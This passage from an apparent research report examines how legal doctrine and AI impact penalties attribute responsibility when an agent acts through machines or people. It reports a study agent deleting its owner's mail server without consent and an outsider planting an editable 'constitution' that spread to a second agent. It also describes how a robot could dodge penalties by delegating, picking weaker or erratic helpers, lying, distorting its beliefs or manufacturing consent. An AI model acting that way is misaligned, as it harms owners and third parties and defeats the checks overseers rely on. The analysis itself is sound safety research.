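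Kennedy would have a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure, assuming Bosque would have lived if Kennedy hadn't given him the syringe. The judges held that Bosque had decided for himself to inject the drug, though they didn't deny that Kennedy had helped. They also held that the criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions, with exceptions for people who are too young or not fully responsible, and for duress, deception or mistake.

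### How the law reaches the person behind

If the law stopped there, anyone could escape punishment by getting someone else to commit the crime. Three doctrines prevent this, and each depends on different facts.

Innocent agency applies when the person who carries out the act doesn't understand it or can't be held responsible. In R v Michael (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, saying it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, and a young child later gave it to the baby, who died. The court held the mother guilty of murder, as though she had given the poison herself. Neither the nurse nor the child had made the kind of informed choice that breaks a causal chain, so the law could treat them much like instruments.

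Complicity applies when the person who carries out the crime knows what they are doing. In English law, someone who aids, encourages or procures an offence can be guilty of the same offence. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the offence would have failed without the help. In *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985), the legal scholar Sanford Kadish explained that the law doesn't regard one person's free choice as something another person caused, so it needs complicity as a separate ground for punishing the helper.

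Complicity normally requires an offence by someone else. Bosque committed no homicide offence by injecting himself, so the doctrine couldn't make Kennedy guilty of manslaughter. An accomplice must also intend to assist or encourage the crime, as the UK Supreme Court held in R v Jogee (2016). Foreseeing the crime may be evidence of that intention but isn't a substitute for it. An attribution rule modelled on complicity would therefore depend heavily on how it formally defined intention.

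An employer's liability depends on its relationship with the wrongdoer, not on anyone's state of mind. An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose them carefully and told them not to do it. It generally doesn't have to pay for the wrongs of an independent contractor, such as a locksmith hired for one job. The wrong must also be closely enough connected with the work. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge.

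### The objection that free acts have causes too

The main philosophical objection to the intervening-act principle is that choices have causes too. People break into houses because someone has paid them, threatened them or given them the idea. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) that nothing about causation itself explains why it should stop at a voluntary act. A choice could literally break the causal chain only if nothing earlier had caused it, and the law would then depend on a very controversial theory of free will.

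The fruit example supports this objection. The second person takes the banana freely, in accordance with their own preferences, but the first person's choice still helps explain why they took it. Lorini and Sartor base their account on the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that someone acts freely if they would have acted differently had they chosen to. On that view, a free act can also have causes outside the person.

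Defenders of the principle can reply that adults should answer for their own decisions, so it would be unfair to punish Kennedy for Bosque's. This is a better defence, but it makes the principle depend on the purpose of the rule, as English courts have sometimes accepted. In the Empress Car Company case, a stranger opened the tap on a diesel tank in the company's yard, and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords held in 1998 that the company had caused the pollution, even though the stranger acted deliberately, because the law required the company to guard against ordinary events of that sort. The judges in Kennedy's case accepted that decision for pollution but refused to extend it to manslaughter.

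Fairness gives designers little reason to excuse a household robot for a neighbour's free decision, because they set a penalty to change what the robot does and don't wrong it by penalising it for someone else's choice. But excluding such decisions from the penalty also discourages the "clingy" control over other people that Turner wanted to prevent. Which free choices to exclude therefore depends partly on how much control over people the robot should have.

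### Harm by delegated AI agents

These questions have become practical as people give AI agents access to their email and computers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make language-model agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, but other people could also send it messages.

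In one case, someone asked an agent they did not own to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails and instead deleted its owner's entire mail server without the owner's knowledge or consent. Shapira and colleagues name five parties who might be to blame: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't set up access controls, the developers whose software gave the agent unrestricted access to commands, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, adding that psychology, philosophy and law approach it differently. They use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and do not claim that the agent is a moral agent.

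The formal measures help only partly here. If a different decision by any one of the five would have saved the mail server, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Their degrees of blame could differ, since the developers may have had more reason than the owner to expect this kind of accident. All five might be excused on grounds of intention if the person who made the request wanted only the secret removed.

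The legal doctrines are also hard to apply. Complicity normally requires someone to have committed an offence, and the law doesn't treat a language model as an offender. Innocent agency covers someone who deliberately uses the agent to destroy a server, but not someone who only asks it to keep a secret. By analogy with employers' liability, the owner or the organisation that deployed the agent would be responsible, but in this case the owner was also the victim.

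Shapira and colleagues observe that when one agent's actions trigger another's, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that are hard to disentangle. In another case, someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could keep editing. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which gave the outsider a way to influence that agent as well.

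They ask builders and deployers to state, at a minimum, what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and which failures remain possible. They also argue that current agents lack reliable ways to verify who is instructing them and whose interests they are supposed to serve. Without that information, an investigator may be unable to tell who made a request, let alone whether that person should answer for what the agent did.

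## Rules of attribution tested on the five cases

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game in which Turner and colleagues later tested attainable utility. It notes that a full account of an agent's effects requires theories of causality and moral responsibility, including for its interactions with other agents, but leaves those theories aside and compares the state of the game with a baseline. A designer who wants to restrain the household robot can't leave them aside, because the robot may act through a machine, a neighbour, a burglar or the occupant. Five attribution rules are worth comparing:

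- The inaction rule charges the robot for every effect that would have been absent if it had done nothing from the start.
- The instruction rule charges it for whatever it and its machines do, and for whatever other agents do in carrying out its instructions or requests.
- The intention rule charges it for the effects it acted to bring about, whether as ends or as means.
- The foresight rule charges it for the effects it expected, unless a free and informed person chose them.
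- The team rule treats the robot and its helpers as one agent, and charges for any change in what they could do together.

In each case, the effect is that someone can now get into a house that was locked before. Assume that a forced door stays open, and that the robot could open 5 doors on the street by itself but 50 with its helper. None of the works cited applies these rules to the five cases, so every verdict in the table is this report's own analysis.

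| Case | Inaction rule | Instruction rule | Intention rule | Foresight rule | Team rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The helper forces the lock | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays for 45 doors |
| A neighbour knowingly breaks in | Pays | Pays | Pays | Does not pay | Pays for 1 door, or more if the neighbour counts as a helper |
| A deceived neighbour breaks in | Pays | Pays only if a lie counts as a request | Pays | Pays | Pays for 1 door, or more if the neighbour counts as a helper |
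| A burglar hears the weather report | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays for 1 door |
| The occupant hands over the key | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays only if the robot deceived or pressured the occupant | Pays for 1 door |

The instruction rule gives an odd result for the two neighbours. The robot asked one of them to break in. It lied to the other, saying that its owner had lost the key, and expected that neighbour to break in out of kindness. Unless designers count the lie as a request, the robot is penalized only for the honest request. Under the foresight rule, it is penalized only for the lie. The honest request is excused because the neighbour agreed to the break-in, even though the occupant never did.

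The team rule penalizes the robot even for the burglary, because the robot could now walk through the broken door itself. Every rule except the foresight rule also penalizes the robot for the occupant's key, even if it got the key through a fair bargain.

### The inaction rule and clinginess

Applying the inaction rule requires knowing what everybody would have done if the robot had done nothing. The better the robot can work this out, the more effects it finds that it would be penalized for. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect the rule to push agents towards doing nothing most strongly when they predict consequences well. They don't want to limit foresight, because an agent needs it to avoid side effects at all. The rule discourages the weather report, and it would discourage reading out a bus timetable for the same reason.

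A robot that does act can lower its penalty by stopping people from reacting. Amodei and colleagues described an early form of this problem in 2016, warning that an agent penalised for changing its environment will also resist changes caused by nature or other agents. Turner later called such agents clingy.

Krakovna and colleagues gave a formal test for this kind of interference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They remove the task reward and leave only the reward or penalty meant to prevent side effects. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be what policy $\pi$ then earns from the starting state. The agent has an incentive to interfere if, for some $\pi$,

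$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_\varnothing(s_0),$$

where the right side is what it earns by doing nothing.

A robot under the inaction rule passes this test, because doing nothing incurs no penalty and no policy can do better. But the test covers only the start. Suppose the robot has already given the forecast, which raised the risk of a burglary from 1% to 3%, and that the penalty for a burglary is 100. The robot's expected penalty is now 2. If it stands at the occupant's gate all night and turns away every caller, it removes the added risk, and the penalty for intruding on the callers might be only 0.5, so the robot does better by guarding the gate.

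In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner blamed clinginess partly on models that treat people as mere objects. Someone could start a forest fire by lighting it, by persuading another person to light it, or by setting off a long chain of accidents. If they knew all the consequences, Turner saw no clear difference in responsibility between the three, since in each case the forest burns if and only if they act. An agent held responsible for all such effects might take precautions everywhere its influence could reach.

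Turner then tried to separate the agent's effects from other people's by removing the agent's actions while keeping everyone else's fixed. Removing the agent and letting people respond wouldn't separate them, because people change their behaviour in response to what the agent does. Turner's method fails when a person's action depends on something the agent did earlier. If the agent pushes a vase to the left and a person smashes it there, the same blow would have missed without the push. The agent is therefore penalized for a vase that someone else chose to break.

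Turner's final version compares the agent's plan up to each turn with the same plan cut short one turn earlier. It counts only effects that happen, so an agent that knocks a vase off a table and catches it receives no penalty. Turner assumes that the agent can predict everyone perfectly and that designers can identify every other agent involved.

According to Turner, not holding the agent responsible for people's choices cures clinginess but lets the agent use people to escape the penalty. Turner came to see these two faults as opposite ends of a continuum. Clinginess arises when the agent is held responsible for everything, which gives it a reason to stop people from acting. At the other end, the agent is never held responsible for people's choices and is safe only if nobody can corrupt those people.

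Turner guessed that a better rule, if there is one, might use something equivalent to the Shapley value. Under such a rule, the household robot could reduce its penalty by acting through a longer chain of people. If the robot's request and one neighbour's agreement are both necessary, the robot receives half the penalty. If the request passes through nine neighbours, each of whom could have stopped it, the robot receives a tenth.

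The other four rules differ in how much clinginess they produce. The intention rule produces none, because it doesn't penalize the robot for reactions the robot didn't seek. The instruction rule gives the robot a reason to control only its machines and the people carrying out its requests. Controlling the machines is desirable, since the robot should switch off any that misbehave, but it is less desirable for the robot to hover over a neighbour who has agreed to move a chair.

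Under the foresight rule, the robot has no reason to restrain informed adults, but it still incurs a penalty for what a child or a misinformed adult does. It could respond by correcting the adult's mistake or by locking the child indoors. Under the team rule, if a friendly neighbour counts as a helper, the robot's penalty rises when the neighbour buys a crowbar, so the robot has a reason to hide the crowbar or end the friendship.

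The inaction rule also fails to hold the agent responsible for an open door if a burglar would soon have forced it anyway. A commenter on Turner's post pointed out that an agent isn't penalized for effects that are too hard to model, which gives it a reason to act through those effects.

### The instruction rule

To apply the instruction rule, an investigator must know who started the chain of delegation. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one agent gives a task to another, which uses third-party software to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request, but not that the first agent assigned the task.

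The rule must also apply the full penalty to the delegating agent. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) instead divides responsibility along the chain. Suppose an agent receives a whole task and passes a fraction $\alpha$ of the decision to a helper that delegates no further. The agent then keeps $1-\alpha$ of the responsibility and the helper takes $\alpha$. The shares are intended for audits, to show who bears the most responsibility after an accident. Using them to divide penalties would reward delegation. A robot that left 90% of the decision to its helper would receive a tenth of the penalty, and one that left the whole decision to its helper would receive none.

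Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose "liability firebreaks" to prevent this. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an external email.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) puts a version of the instruction rule into a language model's prompt. The prompt warns the delegating agent that it is fully responsible for its subordinate's violations, and that its performance score will fall if the subordinate triggers any alerts. But an agent trying to protect its score could choose a subordinate that does harm without triggering alerts.

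The household robot can escape the rule more easily if it avoids giving instructions. It can instead lie, drop a hint, or announce a reward for whoever brings a carpet cleaner by six o'clock. Designers could count all of these as requests, but they would need to know what the robot was trying to achieve to tell a hint from an idle remark.

The rule also discourages ordinary delegation. If the robot hires a locksmith to open its owner's front door, the rule penalizes the robot for any damage the locksmith does, no matter how carefully it chose the locksmith.

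### The intention rule

Suppose two robots give a burglar the same forecast, and the same burglary follows in each case. One robot was answering a question about the weather. The other hoped the burglar would break a door so that the robot could get through and fetch the carpet cleaner. The intention rule should count the burglary against only the second robot, but nobody can tell which robot that is without knowing why each one spoke.

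Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base their main definition of intention on what the agent believes and values. Because the beliefs of a real AI system are hard to examine, they also use the behavioural test. They prove that the two approaches agree if the agent responds optimally whenever a tester guarantees an outcome, and switches policy only when switching makes it strictly better off.

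Real systems don't meet those conditions exactly. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

Even if we knew the robot's reasons perfectly, the intention rule would still excuse the kind of side effect that impact penalties were designed to prevent. Like the robot that wakes the neighbour's baby, a robot that walks through a vase to save a second doesn't intend the damage. A wider legal notion, indirect intent, includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. This would cover the vase, but only by adding a test of what the robot foresaw.

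The robot can also avoid forming the intention. It could build a capable machine, tell it to get the carpet clean by six o'clock, and never consider how the machine will do so. On Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes it can influence. If the robot's model of the world contains no break-in, the robot doesn't intend one, although the machine does.

The rule also discourages the robot from bargaining openly for the key. The robot is trying to get the occupant to hand over the key, so the rule penalizes it no matter how fair the offer is.

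### The foresight rule

The foresight rule covers the vase case. Applying it requires knowing what the robot expected, but not what it wanted. If a person acted, it also requires knowing whether that person was free and informed. A robot can therefore recruit a willing burglar without penalty, as long as it tells the burglar the truth. The rule also discourages helping people who can't make an informed choice. For example, a robot that teaches a child to cook expects some burnt pans and is penalized for them.

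*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, treats a third party's free choice as reducing responsibility but not removing it. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks in. The first locksmith is more culpable, but both may have acted wrongly. The document also asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. In the weather report case, this test gives little weight to the rare burglar.

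For the gravest harms, Anthropic sets absolute limits on what Claude itself does, but does not ask it to prevent others from causing those harms. This avoids clinginess, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also means Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even to stop someone else's attack with a biological weapon. The limits mainly apply when Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that an action falls into a forbidden category, so Claude could unknowingly contribute to a pandemic without breaking them.

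Whether a foresight rule rewards ignorance depends on how designers write it. Suppose the robot can send out a machine that will either rent a carpet cleaner or break into the house to get one, and the robot thinks the probability of a break-in is 0.3. A clean carpet has a value of 0.5, a break-in has a value of −1, and a free test would show which the machine will do.

If the rule counts only effects that the robot thought more likely than not, the robot receives no penalty for sending the untested machine and gains 0.5. If it tests the machine first, it has a 0.3 probability of learning that the machine would break in, and it would then keep the machine at home. Its expected gain with the test is $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, so the robot does better by skipping it.

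If the penalty is instead the probability that the robot assigned to the break-in, sending the untested machine is worth $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. Testing is still worth 0.35, so the robot runs the test. But the robot could lower this penalty by distorting its own model of the world, as Naiff and Goel fear.

Delegation can leave an agent ignorant even when nobody intends it. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested language-model agents that had sub-agents read stored material for them. When the sub-agent was a weaker model, its summary kept a warning sign about a claim's origin in only 96 of 180 cases, and the delegating agent adopted the claim 75 times. When both agents used the same strong model, errors were no more common than when that model read the material itself. An agent penalized only for effects it foresaw would have a reason to choose a weaker model to do its reading.

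The law has ways of dealing with people who avoid finding out about a risk. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) discusses recklessness and negligence as lower levels of intent. Under the US Model Penal Code, recklessness means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, judged by the standard of a law-abiding person in the same situation. A robot that never learned of the risk isn't reckless, so designers would also need a negligence standard that covers what it should have known.

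It is unclear what that standard would be. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that legal tests based on a "reasonable person" or a "guilty mind" don't transfer easily to AI agents, and mentions a "reasonable robot" as one possible replacement. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. The household robot could exploit this by choosing an erratic helper and truthfully saying it didn't know what the helper would do.

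### The team rule

The team rule is close to the penalty Armstrong would have liked to apply to the agent and its helper together. It is the only one of the five rules that penalizes the robot for doors its helper could open but leaves shut.

Under the team rule, designers would need a list of the team's members and an estimate of their combined abilities. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a related legal problem. The law has to tell AIs apart, because a sanction won't deter an AI that behaves badly if the consequences fall on a different one. Designers must also know when several AIs belong together. Otherwise, the robot could remove its lock-forcing machine from the team by giving it to the neighbour, then wait for the machine to force the lock as programmed.

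The rule discourages most kinds of useful help. If the robot buys a second vacuum cleaner, repairs an old machine or trains an assistant, the team can do more than before, so the rule penalizes the robot even if nobody is harmed.

### A combined rule

Designers can inspect and test a machine that the robot builds, but they can't do the same with a neighbour. They might therefore combine two rules:

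- The robot pays for everything done by a machine it built or launched, whether or not it foresaw the result.
- When a person acts because of something the robot did, the robot pays in proportion to how much it expected to raise the probability of that act. It pays nothing if the people who bear the effect freely agreed to it and knew the relevant facts.

This rule depends on whether the occupant agreed to the break-in, not whether the neighbour did. The robot is therefore penalised for the helper and, assuming it expected them to act, for both neighbours. Its penalty for the burglar is at most small, equal to the added risk it expected, and the value of a good forecast can outweigh that penalty. It is not penalised for the key if the occupant accepted an honest offer, but it is if it lied or wore the occupant down. These verdicts are again this report's own analysis, and they seem closer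 to ordinary judgement than those of any of the five rules alone.

The strict part also gives the robot good reasons to test a machine before launching it and to keep a way to stop it. But it doesn't limit abilities that a machine never uses, so a designer worried about those would still need something like the team rule.

An AI that already belongs to a delivery company fits neither part, because the robot didn't build it and it isn't a person. Designers could extend the strict rule to any AI the robot instructs, or penalize the robot for choosing one carelessly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a legal rule like the second option, under which a principal who fails to take reasonable care in selecting an agent can be liable for the resulting harm. Such a rule would discourage the robot from picking an erratic AI, but someone would again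 have to decide how much care is reasonable.

The part of the rule that covers people also brings back some clinginess. The robot is penalized for the burglar's free choice if it expected the forecast to encourage him, so it still has some reason to stand at the gate.

The most serious objection is that the robot itself can obtain the consent that excuses it. It has a reason to seek that consent whenever it would otherwise be penalized. In the experiment with charity donations, Claude Opus 4.6 was already more persuasive than professional fundraisers. A much more capable agent might get people to agree to almost anything and still satisfy the rule as written.

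Designers can exclude manipulated consent, but the rule then depends on a disputed definition of manipulation. Impact penalties were attractive largely because they seemed to offer a way to make a capable agent safer before anyone had settled such disputes.

Consent can also be doubtful when nobody lies. Tomašev and colleagues note that algorithms in ride-hailing and logistics already assign tasks to workers and set their performance targets. A courier directed by such an algorithm has agreed to the job but may have little practical freedom to refuse a particular delivery. An AI that managed people this way could get them to agree to thousands of small risks without persuading anyone.

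Designers could refuse to count any agreement the robot obtained itself, and require a person to ask instead. The robot could still influence how that person described the request. It would also need to fetch its owner to ask a neighbour for permission to rest a ladder against the garden wall.
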